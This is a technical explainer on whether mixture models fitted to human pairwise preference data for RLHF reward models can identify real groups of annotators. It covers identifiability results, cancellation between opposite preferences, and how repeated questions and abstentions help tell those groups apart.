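# Identifying latent annotator groups in mixture models of human preference data

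## Preference data, reward models and mixtures

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgments. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Many people make many such comparisons, and the developer uses them to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a number, so that preferred responses tend to get higher numbers. The developer then trains the chatbot further to produce responses with high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

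Annotators, the people who do the comparing, disagree with one another. Some researchers therefore fit a mixture model, which uses several reward functions at once, each accounting for part of the data. Each fitted preference pattern is called a component. Components are parts of the fitted model and don't necessarily correspond to annotator groups, meaning sets of people who share stable preferences, because a fit can produce components even where no such groups exist.

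### From one comparison to a reward

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. Its developer asks users which responses they find more helpful. Response A includes information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, and response B covers something else instead. A user from a wealthy family picks B. This comparison gives one data point, made up of the prompt, the preferred response (B) and the rejected response (A).

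The standard way to turn such data into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability.

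To fit the model, the developer looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

where $y_i^+$ is the winner of comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ the loser. Suppose 80 of 100 users choose B over A. With no other data, the best fit puts B ahead by $\log(80/20) \approx 1.39$, because $\sigma(1.39) = 0.8$.

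That figure of 1.39 would be the same whether 80 users always chose B and 20 always chose A, or every user chose B four times out of five. Only the first case shows persistent disagreement, which is variation between people that remains when each of them answers again. The Bradley-Terry model with a single reward describes the second case. It implicitly assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. When they don't, the model learns a reward for an average rater who does not correspond to "any individual annotator", in the words of *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences between raters.

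This average is taken over votes, so it doesn't reflect how strongly users feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when every pair of responses is equally likely to come up, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another one. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, accordingly treat reward modelling as an implicit election. Suppose the 80 wealthy users value B over A by one unit each, the 20 poorer users value A over B by ten units each, and everyone picks the response they value more. A is better by an average of 1.2 units per user, but the fitted reward still ranks B higher, and further training makes the chatbot mention the Pell Grant less.

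Averaging can also favour a response that nobody likes. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators comparing coffees at different temperatures, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot. They pooled the answers without recording who gave them, and the model they trained on those answers favoured lukewarm coffee. They also trained a language model on pooled choices from a simulated annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones. It produced medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator would have.

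### The mixture, written twice

A mixture model replaces the single reward $r$ with $K$ rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, whose mixing weights $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ sum to 1. There are two ways to write the probability of the data under such a model, and the difference affects everything that follows.

Suppose first that the data are anonymous: nothing records which comparisons came from the same person. The model then draws a component afresh for each comparison. Writing $p_k(i)$ for the Bradley-Terry probability that component $k$ gives to the choice observed in comparison $i$, the likelihood is

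$$L_{\text{anonymous}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, p_k(i)$$

In annotator-linked data an identifier ties each person's answers together. The model can then draw a component once per annotator and keep it for all of that annotator's answers. If annotator $j$ gives $T_j$ answers, and $p_k(j,t)$ is the probability of the $t$-th under component $k$,

$$L_{\text{linked}} = \prod_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{t=1}^{T_j} p_k(j,t)$$

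Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, compare the two forms for choice data in general and note that they differ only in where the product appears. The forms are identical if every annotator answers only once, so identifiers add information only when someone answers more than once. The paper's example has two equally common types of people, one that chooses option 1 with probability 0.9 and one that chooses it with probability 0.1. For a new person's single choice, the mixture gives option 1 a probability of 0.5, which is no better than chance. But the linked form gives a probability of 0.82 that a person makes the same choice twice, compared with 0.5 if the two choices were independent. The evidence for the two types is the correlation between one person's answers, which is lost when the data don't record who gave each answer.

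Anonymous data can also show subtler signs of a mixture. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, a reward-modelling method, proved that when choices come from a mixture of diverse subpopulations, a single Bradley-Terry reward leaves an error that no richer reward function can remove. A small example shows how a misfit can arise. Suppose half the choices come from a component that prefers response 1 to 2 and response 2 to 3 with probability 90% each, and so, by the Bradley-Terry formula, prefers 1 to 3 with probability 98.8%. The other half are coin flips. The pooled preferences are then 70%, 70% and 74%, but a single reward that matches the first two has to predict 84% for the third. A mixture can therefore fit anonymous data better than a single reward, although the evidence for it comes from a pattern across several pairs rather than from any individual annotator's choices.

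The models also differ in what the mixing weight measures, which is a share of people in the linked model and a share of comparisons in the anonymous model. These shares can differ greatly. If 80 annotators from one group answer 5 comparisons each and 20 from another answer 50 each, the smaller group makes up 20% of the people but supplies 71% of the comparisons. Even when everyone answers equally often, a weight of 0.3 in the anonymous model is equally consistent with 30% of people always following the component and with everyone following it 30% of the time.

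Terms such as "user type" and "subpopulation" do not always refer to groups of annotators. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, draw a component for each comparison and call it a user type. Shen and colleagues assign each annotation to a component, with weights that depend on the prompt, and call the components subpopulations. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, draw one latent type per annotator in their algorithm, so "type" does refer to a person there.

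### Which component an annotator belongs to

Once a linked mixture has rewards and weights, Bayes' rule gives the membership probability, the model's probability that annotator $j$ belongs to component $k$:

$$\gamma_{jk} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_{t} p_k(j,t)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \pi_l \prod_{t} p_l(j,t)}$$

For example, suppose a mixture has two components with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and an annotator has answered three comparisons. Component 1 gives the annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Component 2 gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

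| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product of the three probabilities | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| Weight × product | 0.0288 | 0.072 |
| Membership probability | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Before this person answers any questions, the model gives them a 0.20 probability of belonging to component 2. The first answer raises that to 0.53 and the second to 0.75. The third lowers it to 0.71 because component 1 predicts that answer slightly better.

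Without the identifier, Bayes' rule can be applied to only one answer at a time. The same three choices then have probabilities of 0.53, 0.40 and 0.17 of belonging to component 2. Two of the three are therefore more likely to belong to component 1, even though this person probably belongs to component 2.

Chidambaram and colleagues also use membership probabilities to fit the mixture, through expectation-maximisation. This algorithm alternates between computing every annotator's membership probabilities under the current components and refitting each component to all the answers, weighted by those probabilities. Each component's new mixing weight is its average membership probability over annotators.

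A membership probability of 0.71 is easy to overinterpret because it is relative to the components in the model. An annotator's membership probabilities always sum to 1, even if the annotator answers at random or has values that match neither component.

### What "identifiable" means

A fitted mixture always returns some components. Whether the data could have returned different ones is the question of identifiability. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, give the classical definition. A model with parameters $\theta$ implies a probability distribution $P_\theta$ over possible data, and the parameters are identifiable if different values always imply different distributions:

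$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

For a preference mixture, $\theta$ consists of the rewards and the mixing weights. The rewards need a fixed zero point because adding a constant to all of them does not change the preference probabilities.

No mixture with two or more components is strictly identifiable, because renumbering the components changes the parameters but not the likelihood. A mixture with $K$ components has $K!$ equivalent numberings. This does no harm to a maximum-likelihood fit, though it can cause trouble in Bayesian ones. Allman and colleagues therefore count parameters as identifiable if the distribution determines them up to renumbering, which is the usual definition for mixtures.

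A further relaxation, generic identifiability, allows identification to fail on a set of parameter values of measure zero, such as a line in a plane. For instance, if two components have exactly the same rewards, any split of the weight between them gives the same data, but rewards picked at random from a continuous range would never coincide exactly. Zhang and colleagues proved generic identifiability for two-component Bradley-Terry mixtures on anonymous comparisons of at least five items. Chidambaram and colleagues point to a less contrived exception, a population split evenly between exactly opposite preferences, where each item in every pair is preferred 50% of the time.

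Counting parameters is not enough to show that a mixture model is identifiable. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes of people and four yes-or-no questions. It has 14 parameters, and the space of possible answer distributions has 15 dimensions. But the distributions the model can produce have only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values give the same distribution of answers.

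All of these definitions assume that the distribution of the data is known exactly. Having too little data is a separate problem that collecting more can solve. With 100 votes on a pair, the percentage preferring one response is uncertain by about 10 points either way; with 10,000 votes, it is uncertain by about 1 point. But Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that even an exactly known 50% on one pair is consistent with a population of people who each choose at random, two equal groups with firm, opposite preferences, or a population of people who have no preference but had to choose because the interface required it. More anonymous votes on that pair would not distinguish these cases.

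A failed optimisation is a separate problem. Expectation-maximisation moves towards a higher likelihood but can stop at a local maximum, a solution better than all its neighbours but worse than the best. The algorithm may therefore miss the components even when the data determine them. The usual precaution is to run it from many random starting points. If the runs end at different likelihoods, some of them have failed. If they end at the same likelihood with components that differ by more than their numbering, the solutions fit the available data equally well, and only a proof or a larger sample can settle whether more data of the same kind would distinguish them. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* (Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues, 2025) examined 313 published analyses that use this sort of model to sort people into classes. In 84% of them, the researchers did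 not report their starting values, so a reader cannot rule out a local maximum.

### Three claims about a group

A researcher who reports three groups of annotators may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that a mixture with three components predicts choices better than a single reward does. The second is that only these components are compatible with the data. The third is that the components correspond to three kinds of people.

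A test of prediction needs choices that the model has not seen and a clear statement of what the forecaster knows. In two collections of choice data, Hess and van Cranenburgh found that more than 90% of the improvement in fit from linked mixtures came from capturing the similarity among each person's choices. That part of the improvement does not help predict a single choice by a new person. On the collection with a median of 23 choices per person, one mixture fitted far better than a model without mixing, yet it gave the actual choices of new people an average probability of 0.739, against 0.778 for the simpler model. The mixture predicted better than the simpler model once the forecasts could use a person's own earlier choices. A mixture may therefore predict better only for annotators whose earlier choices are available.

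Two sets of mixture components that imply the same distribution predict equally well, so good predictions are not evidence that the fitted components are unique. Showing uniqueness requires an identifiability result for the type of data used, enough data, and a successful optimisation.

Even unique components may not correspond to different kinds of people. Two components may rank all responses in the same order and differ only in how likely annotators are to choose the higher-ranked response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a model of this variation that gives each annotator a "rationality" parameter, and the natural reading is that some annotators are careful and others careless, but all have the same values. Sorgente and colleagues describe a related problem in latent class analysis called the "salsa effect", in which a model made to find several classes in a population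 that has none tends to return mild, medium and hot versions of one pattern. To support the claim that components correspond to kinds of people, researchers can test, for example, whether annotators give the same sort of answers when asked again, or whether the same classes appear in a new sample.

Components can also reflect which criterion was rated. Shen and colleagues trained their mixture on data that included two sets in which each pair of responses had ratings on several criteria. They turned the ratings on each criterion into separate comparisons, dropped the pairs on which all criteria agreed, and pooled the rest. The disagreement in those two sets is by construction between criteria, so a component that captured one criterion perfectly would still not represent a group of annotators.

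## What anonymous pairwise votes can reveal about groups

A researcher needs to know whether the votes determine the mixture's components before asking whether a component matches a kind of person. This matters most for anonymous data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that large preference datasets are often anonymous or have too few comparisons per person to study people individually.

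Whether anonymous pairwise votes can reveal groups depends on which distributions of preferences are allowed. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if a population's preferences can have any distribution, one binary choice per person does not identify it, even with infinitely many people. Zhang and colleagues prove that anonymous votes do generically identify the distribution if it is a mixture of only two Bradley-Terry components. The restriction matters because votes from people with opposite values cancel.

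### Opposite values cancel

Chidambaram and colleagues suppose every response has known features, such as scores for relevance, informativeness and style. Each annotator weighs these features by a personal vector $\beta$, so the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\beta^\top \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ lists the features. The vector $\beta$ follows a distribution $f$ across the population. The question is whether the votes determine $f$.

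They don't, and the proof takes one line. Let half the people hold $\beta$ and the other half hold $-\beta$. If the first half sees a reward gap of $t$ between two responses, the second half sees a gap of $-t$, and the share voting for response 1 is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-t) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

because $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$. This is true for every pair of responses and every $\beta$. A population divided over length therefore produces the same votes as a population divided over politeness, or one in which everybody tosses a coin.

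Zhang and colleagues describe two populations that anonymous pairwise votes can't tell apart. In the first, half the people like items 1 and 2 and the other half dislike both. In the second, half like item 1 and dislike item 2, and the other half like item 2 and dislike item 1. Everyone places the remaining items in the middle. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations, so the votes don't even show whether the people who like item 1 also like item 2.

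Chidambaram and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each user cast one vote and had one of three personalities, held by 30%, 30% and 40% of users. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first. Their expectation-maximisation algorithm fitted one language model per component, and they scored each personality on the model that suited it best. That model predicted the third personality's choices 65.1% of the time, but the two opposed personalities' choices only 51.5% and 55.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the true labels were available in training, the opposed personalities were the easiest to predict, at 76.0% and 77.3%, compared with 71.0% for the third.

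### Opposed groups of unequal size

The groups need not be equal for this to cause trouble. Suppose a share $w$ of the votes comes from people with values $\beta$ and a smaller share $w'$ from people with values $-\beta$, with $w + w' = 1$. Then

$$w\,\sigma(t) + w'\,\sigma(-t) = 2w' \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (w - w')\,\sigma(t)$$

We can see why by pairing each member of the smaller group with a member of the larger one. On average, each pair casts one vote for each response, as two people voting by coin toss would. The remaining $w - w'$ of the annotators, all from the larger group, still follow $\beta$.

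With groups of 60% and 40%, the couples make up 80% of the population and the surplus is 20%. The votes are then identical to those of a population in which 20% have a preference and 80% choose at random. Intermediate populations fit too:

| Hold $\beta$ | Hold $-\beta$ | Choose at random | Votes for response 1 when $t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 57.6% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 57.6% |
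| 20% | 0% | 80% | 57.6% |

The rows also match in the last column for every other value of $t$, so more comparisons of this kind would not tell them apart. But the population in the first row has a large, coherent minority, while the one in the last row has no opposition.

The identity also works in reverse, which may be the more common problem. Suppose all annotators share the same values but click at random one time in ten. Their votes match those of a population in which 95% hold $\beta$ and 5% hold $-\beta$. Fitting a mixture to such data can therefore produce a small dissenting group when the annotators were only careless.

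### Two components and five items

How, then, can Zhang and colleagues obtain a positive result? They consider $n$ items and assume that the share of votes for item $i$ over item $j$ is known exactly, for every pair. Writing $r$ and $s$ for the rewards in the two components and $\pi$ for the weight of the first, each pair gives one equation:

$$\pi\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) + (1-\pi)\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) = \eta_{ij}$$

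where $\eta_{ij}$ is the known vote share. Fixing one item's reward at zero in each component leaves $n-1$ unknown rewards per component. With the mixing weight, that makes $2n-1$ unknowns, against $n(n-1)/2$ equations. A third component adds another $n-1$ rewards and another weight.

| Items | Equations | Unknowns with two components | Unknowns with three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
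| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

With four items there are 6 equations for 7 unknowns, so infinitely many mixtures typically fit the same votes. With five there are 10 equations for 9 unknowns, so a unique solution is possible. But having more equations than unknowns doesn't prove that the solution is unique, as the model with three classes and four questions showed, so Zhang and colleagues needed another argument.

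The proof starts with five items and uses polynomial equations to relate a mixture to its vote shares. For one particular mixture, a computation in the algebra program Magma showed that these equations have exactly two solutions, the mixture itself and the same mixture with its components renumbered. A result from algebraic geometry extends this from one suitable test case to almost all mixtures. For a sixth item, the first five already fix the mixing weight and the earlier rewards, and the new equations reduce to a linear system for the sixth item's reward in each component. The same step works for every later item.

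"Almost all" excludes mixtures of two exactly opposed groups. Over five items, a mixture of two arbitrary groups has nine free parameters. If the second group must be the exact opposite of the first, only five remain (four rewards and a weight). These mixtures therefore form a five-dimensional surface with measure zero in the nine-dimensional space. Mixtures of one group with values and one that chooses at random lie on another such surface, and the 60/40 identity links the two surfaces.

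Papers can call the same model identifiable and non-identifiable without contradicting each other, because some mean strict identifiability and others mean generic identifiability. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that mixtures of two or more components are not strictly identifiable from pairwise votes, even if versions that differ only in how the components are numbered count as the same. (The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings and is identical to it for pairs.) A single counterexample rules out strict identifiability, so these mixtures could still be generically identifiable.

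The exceptional set has measure zero in the parameter space, but mixtures in it may still be common in human data. Careless annotators are common, and a group that clicks purely at random puts a mixture exactly on the exceptional set. Exact opposition on every item is less plausible, but a controversial question can bring people close to it.

### Why an unrestricted population is harder

The distinction between strict and generic identifiability doesn't fully reconcile the two theorems. Chidambaram and colleagues may have found only a rare bad case, and most distributions of preferences may be recoverable.

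Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, show why that hope fails. In their model each person chooses option 1 if a weighted sum of its features is positive, and the weights $\beta$ vary between people with density $f$. They split $f$ into two parts:

$$f^-(b) = \frac{f(b) - f(-b)}{2}, \qquad f^+(b) = \frac{f(b) + f(-b)}{2}$$

The votes depend only on the odd part, $f^-$. The even part, $f^+$, contributes the same constant whatever its shape. So votes can reveal by how much people with given values outnumber people with the exact opposite values, but not how many there are of each. The same cancellation occurs in the Bradley-Terry model, because $\sigma(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ is an odd function of $t$.

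If the votes cover enough combinations of features, they determine all these surpluses. When nobody in the population has an exact opposite, the surpluses add up to 100% of the people, so there cannot also be a hidden pair of opposed groups. Two components with arbitrary values are usually recoverable because they are rarely exact opposites. In the 60/40 population, the surpluses add up to only 20%, and the other 80% could be any collection of people whose votes cancel.

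Populations with a continuous spread of values usually include people with opposite preferences. If people's taste for longer responses follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of people prefer shorter responses, and their votes cancel those of another 16% with equally strong tastes for longer ones. The votes would be the same if this 32% of the population chose at random. Small changes to the mean or spread don't remove this problem.

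The positive result therefore depends mainly on the assumption of exactly two components, which excludes nearly all the populations in which people's preferences cancel out in the votes. Chidambaram and colleagues say that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum and that discrete types are an approximation. If so, the fitted model may be the only two-component mixture that fits the votes, but many other descriptions of the population may fit them too.

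### Close to the exception

Mixtures near the exceptional set are identifiable in theory, but very different mixtures can predict almost the same votes. For example, suppose two groups vote on five responses to one prompt. Group A casts 60% of the votes and gives the responses rewards of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Group B casts the other 40% and gives them rewards of 0, −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −1.8, which would be exactly opposite if the last were −2.

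In a second mixture, group A casts only 20% of the votes. The other 80% come from people who are indifferent between the first four responses and give the fifth a tiny advantage of 0.07. The two mixtures predict identical vote shares on the six pairs that leave out the fifth response, and shares that differ by at most about half a percentage point on the other four. Even on the pair with the largest gap, the difference reaches two standard errors only after nearly 37,000 votes. A researcher with 1,000 votes per pair is unlikely to be able to distinguish a 40% opposition from widespread indifference.

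Gautier and Kitamura describe a general version of this difficulty. Even when their assumptions make $f$ unique, it does not depend continuously on the vote shares, so small errors in the shares can produce large errors in the estimated distribution. Their estimator has to smooth the result to keep it stable. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a reasonable number of votes is enough to compute the components.

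### When almost every comparison is new

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires exactly two components, pairs drawn from the same set of items, exact vote shares, and choices that follow the logistic curve. A typical RLHF dataset has neither a shared set of items nor exact vote shares, because most of its prompts are different and a language model generates new responses to each one.

In such data, a pair may receive only one vote, which gives very little information about the share of annotators who would prefer each response. Adding prompts does not compensate for this if each prompt has its own two responses, because each one then adds one equation but two unknowns, a reward gap for each component. There would be fewer equations than unknowns even with millions of votes on every pair. To apply the theorem directly, a developer would need at least five responses to one prompt and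 enough votes on each of the ten pairs to estimate the shares precisely.

Reward models compensate for the shortage by sharing information between prompts. They compute the reward from the text, so a vote on one response affects the predicted reward of similar ones. This can make a mixture learnable even when no comparison repeats. But whether the mixture is unique then depends on which functions the model allows, and the theorem about separate items no longer applies.

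The assumption of a logistic curve may also be wrong, and the random clickers above show how much the results depend on it. A population with one set of values and occasional slips has a flatter response curve than $\sigma$. A model that allows for slips can explain this curve with one component, but a model that requires the exact logistic form needs two, and we can't tell from the votes which explanation is right.

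The feature-based models of Chidambaram and colleagues and of Gautier and Kitamura also assume that people's values are independent of the comparisons they see. Randomly assigning prompts to annotators satisfies this assumption. On a chat service where users write their own prompts, people with different interests are likely to judge different material, so votes may differ between topics because the voters differ.

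### Three or more components

For three components, counting equations and unknowns rules out six items or fewer, since six items give 15 equations for 17 unknowns. Seven items give 21 equations for 20 unknowns. In general, $K$ components need at least $2K+1$ items for the equations to outnumber the unknowns, so a five-component model needs eleven items with votes on all 55 pairs.

It is less clear whether having enough equations also makes the solution unique. Zhang and colleagues say their method could in principle handle larger mixtures, but they prove only the case of two. Their theorem applies to data in which every pair of items has been compared. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites it as filling a long-standing gap and adds that many other gaps remain.

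Chen, De and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Algorithms for learning a mixture of linear classifiers*, study a related model with any known number of components, each of which classifies examples by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. As a preference model, this describes groups that always choose the response they value more. Each comparison can be new, since the features carry information from one comparison to the next. Chen and colleagues prove that the votes determine all the components and their mixing weights, unless two components are equal or exactly opposite. This was previously unresolved even for three components.

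The conditions are demanding, however, because the features must follow a Gaussian distribution and the groups must make no errors. The algorithms also need rapidly increasing amounts of data as the weights of two components become nearly equal or nearly opposite. This closeness is measured by $\Delta$, the smallest distance between any component's weights and either another component's weights or their negative. One of the two upper bounds on the data needed grows exponentially in $1/\Delta^2$. The other is polynomial in $1/\Delta$ for a fixed number of components, but exponential in that number. A better algorithm might need less data, but at $\Delta = 0$ no algorithm can succeed in general.

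### What a single vote share allows

All the positive results so far rely on a formula that relates different pairs to each other. Without one, each pair has to be analyzed separately, and Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly what can still be learned from the votes.

In this model, a person may have no preference on a question because the responses seem tied or impossible to compare. The interface still forces a choice, and the person then picks either response with equal probability. For a given question, let $\mu$ be the share voting for response 1 minus the share voting for response 2. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability of having no preference, which measures hidden indifference. A vote for response 1 scores $+1$ and a vote for response 2 scores $-1$. Let $\tau$, the persistent disagreement, be the variance between people in their average scores over hypothetical repetitions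 of the question.

Anonymous votes determine $\mu$. Their theorem is that the combinations of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ compatible with a given $\mu$ are exactly those satisfying

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

The limits arise because someone who often has no preference can't also lean strongly to one side on average. For a 50:50 vote, $\mu = 0$, and the three corners of the permitted region are the three readings mentioned earlier:

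| Reading of a 50:50 vote | Persistent disagreement $\tau$ | Hidden indifference $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference that varies at random from one occasion to the next | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal groups hold firm, opposite preferences | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 |

Every blend of the three is also possible. A 70:30 vote, with $\mu = 0.4$, leaves a smaller but still large region. The vote could come from a firm 70% against a firm 30%, which gives $\tau = 0.84$. It could also come from 40% who firmly prefer response 1 and 60% who are indifferent, which gives $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.24$. Or everyone could choose response 1 seven times out of ten, with no persistent disagreement. At 95:5, hidden indifference can't exceed 10% and persistent disagreement can't exceed 0.19, but only a unanimous vote determines both quantities exactly.

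Saravanan and colleagues model indifferent annotators' votes as fair coin flips because this makes identification easier. If indifferent annotators instead tend to click the response on the left, and the strength of that tendency is unknown, the votes no longer determine even the balance of real preferences. They also prove that when two populations imply the same anonymous votes, any test for telling them apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Asking the same annotators again or letting them abstain avoids this limit because it changes the data.

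The theorem is consistent with the one for two components over five items. Zhang and colleagues get their extra information by assuming that two logistic curves produced the ten vote shares, which restricts the combinations of shares that can occur. How far a researcher can go beyond the limits of Saravanan and colleagues therefore depends on how accurately those curves describe the annotators' votes.

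### What other assumptions buy

Cancellation happens only between people with opposite values, so one remedy is to assume that no such people exist. Gautier and Kitamura show that $f$ is fully recoverable if all values lie on one side of some dividing plane, for example because everyone prefers more of a certain feature or everyone prefers less of it. In economics that feature is often price, since buyers rarely want to pay more for the same thing. For AI responses it might be factual error, if everyone prefers fewer errors when all else is equal. We can partly test this assumption with the votes, because if it holds, the surpluses must add up to the whole population. But the result also requires features that vary without limit in every direction, which excludes yes-or-no features and bounded scores.

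Knowing in advance which options some types never choose can also help identify the types' shares. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) analyse anonymous choices from a single set of options using the equation $p = M\pi$, where $p$ lists the observed shares of the options, $\pi$ the shares of the types, and $M$ each type's probability of choosing each option. The analyst knows only which entries of $M$ are zero, as when vegans never choose a meat dish. Kops and colleagues show that if each type can be matched with a different option that it sometimes chooses, then for almost all values of the other entries, only one $\pi$ fits $p$ for a given $M$. If no such matching exists, several values of $\pi$ always fit.

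The matching condition requires at least as many options as types, so it can hold for at most two types in a single pairwise vote. Even then, the type shares are unique only if the non-zero choice probabilities are known. Suppose 30% of votes go to a meat recipe that vegans never choose. Non-vegans make up 30% of voters if they always choose it, but 60% if they choose it half the time. This approach doesn't apply directly to Bradley-Terry components, because they give every response a non-zero chance of winning.

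More informative answers can also make up for not knowing who gave them. Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, question two people who answer every query without error. Each person names the value that would make two options equally good, rather than choosing between them. For instance, the researchers ask at what price a car with a 400 km range would be as attractive as a car with a 200 km range at €30,000. The answers are €34,000 and €43,000, with no record of who gave which.

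Each pair of answers reveals two rates of exchange between price and range, but not which rate belongs to whom. Further questions therefore span two neighbouring stretches of the price or range scale. The answers depend on which rate on one stretch goes with which rate on the next, so they show which rates belong to the same person. A finite number of such questions provably recovers both people's values completely. Plain votes would reveal far less, since one vote for each car shows only that the two people disagree.

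*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* combines anonymous choices with the time people take to decide, which an interface can record without asking anything extra. Decision time carries information about how strongly people prefer one response, which the choice alone does not. The method uses both to estimate the population's average preference, including its strength. This addresses the problem of many weak preferences outvoting a few strong ones, but an average doesn't show how the population divides into groups.

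## What rankings and several answers per annotator add

Anonymous votes can't show whether a 60:40 split comes from opposed camps, widespread indifference or a slight preference that everyone shares. Richer data can, but each kind relies on its own assumptions.

### The same question, asked twice

The simplest addition is to show an annotator the same comparison again. Annotators with firm views will repeat their answers, while those who choose at random will often change them.

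Saravanan and colleagues turn this into an exact identity. With votes scored $+1$ and $-1$ as before, let $m$ be one person's average score, so that $\mu$ is the mean of $m$ across people and the persistent disagreement $\tau$ is its variance. Let $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$ be two answers from the same person. If they are independent given the person, their product has an expected value of $m^2$ for that person. Averaging over people gives

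$$E\big[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}\big] = E[m^2] = \mu^2 + \tau$$

and therefore

$$\tau = E\big[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}\big] - \mu^2 = \mathrm{Cov}\big(Y^{(1)}, Y^{(2)}\big)$$

Ordinary votes determine $\mu$ and the repeats determine the expected product of an annotator's two answers, so together they determine $\tau$. The product is $+1$ when the two answers match and $-1$ when they differ. An annotator therefore repeats an answer with probability $(1+\mu^2+\tau)/2$, which is $\tau/2$ higher than the probability $(1+\mu^2)/2$ that two different annotators agree.

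Here is the result for three populations that all give response 1 a 60% share of the vote:

| Population | Same annotator repeats the answer | Two annotators agree | Persistent disagreement $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose response 1, 40% always choose response 2 | 100% | 52% | 0.96 |
| 20% always choose response 1, 80% choose at random | 60% | 52% | 0.16 |
| Everyone chooses response 1 six times in ten | 52% | 52% | 0 |

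If the vote share is already known, having about 160 annotators answer the question twice is enough to separate 60% from 52% by two standard errors. Saravanan and colleagues therefore suggest that developers keep anonymous votes as the main source of data and collect repeats on a smaller subset.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that a person's two answers are independent. Suppose everyone leans 60:40, as in the last row, but half the annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. The repeat rate rises from 52% to 76%, and the formula returns $\tau = 0.48$ when the true value is 0. Leaving more time between the two answers reduces this error but gives people longer to change their minds, which biases the estimate the other way.

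Any stable difference between annotators contributes to $\tau$, so even an accurate $\tau$ does not isolate differences in values. Saravanan and colleagues give the examples of annotators who apply different rubrics or interpret the task differently. A habit of clicking the left-hand response would also contribute if the responses kept their positions when the question was repeated, although swapping them the second time would reveal it.

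### An option to abstain

Repeats show that an annotator wavers, but not why. The 80% who choose at random in the second population may have real preferences that change from one occasion to the next, or no preference at all.

If annotators can abstain, the share who abstain is the hidden indifference $\alpha$, and the share choosing response 1 minus the share choosing response 2 is still $\mu$. If the 80% have no preference, 20% of annotators choose response 1, nobody chooses response 2, and the rest abstain. But the first and third populations both still produce a 60:40 vote with no abstentions.

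Saravanan and colleagues prove that adding repeats to anonymous votes determines $\mu$ and $\tau$, adding abstentions determines $\mu$ and $\alpha$, and determining all three requires both additions. They also ran a simulation in which each question needed one of three treatments: averaging out noise, personalising the response, or asking for more information. The questions had matching anonymous votes, so a rule based on those votes alone did little better than chance. Repeats identified the questions that needed personalisation, and abstentions identified those that needed more information. Only a rule that used both reliably chose all three treatments.

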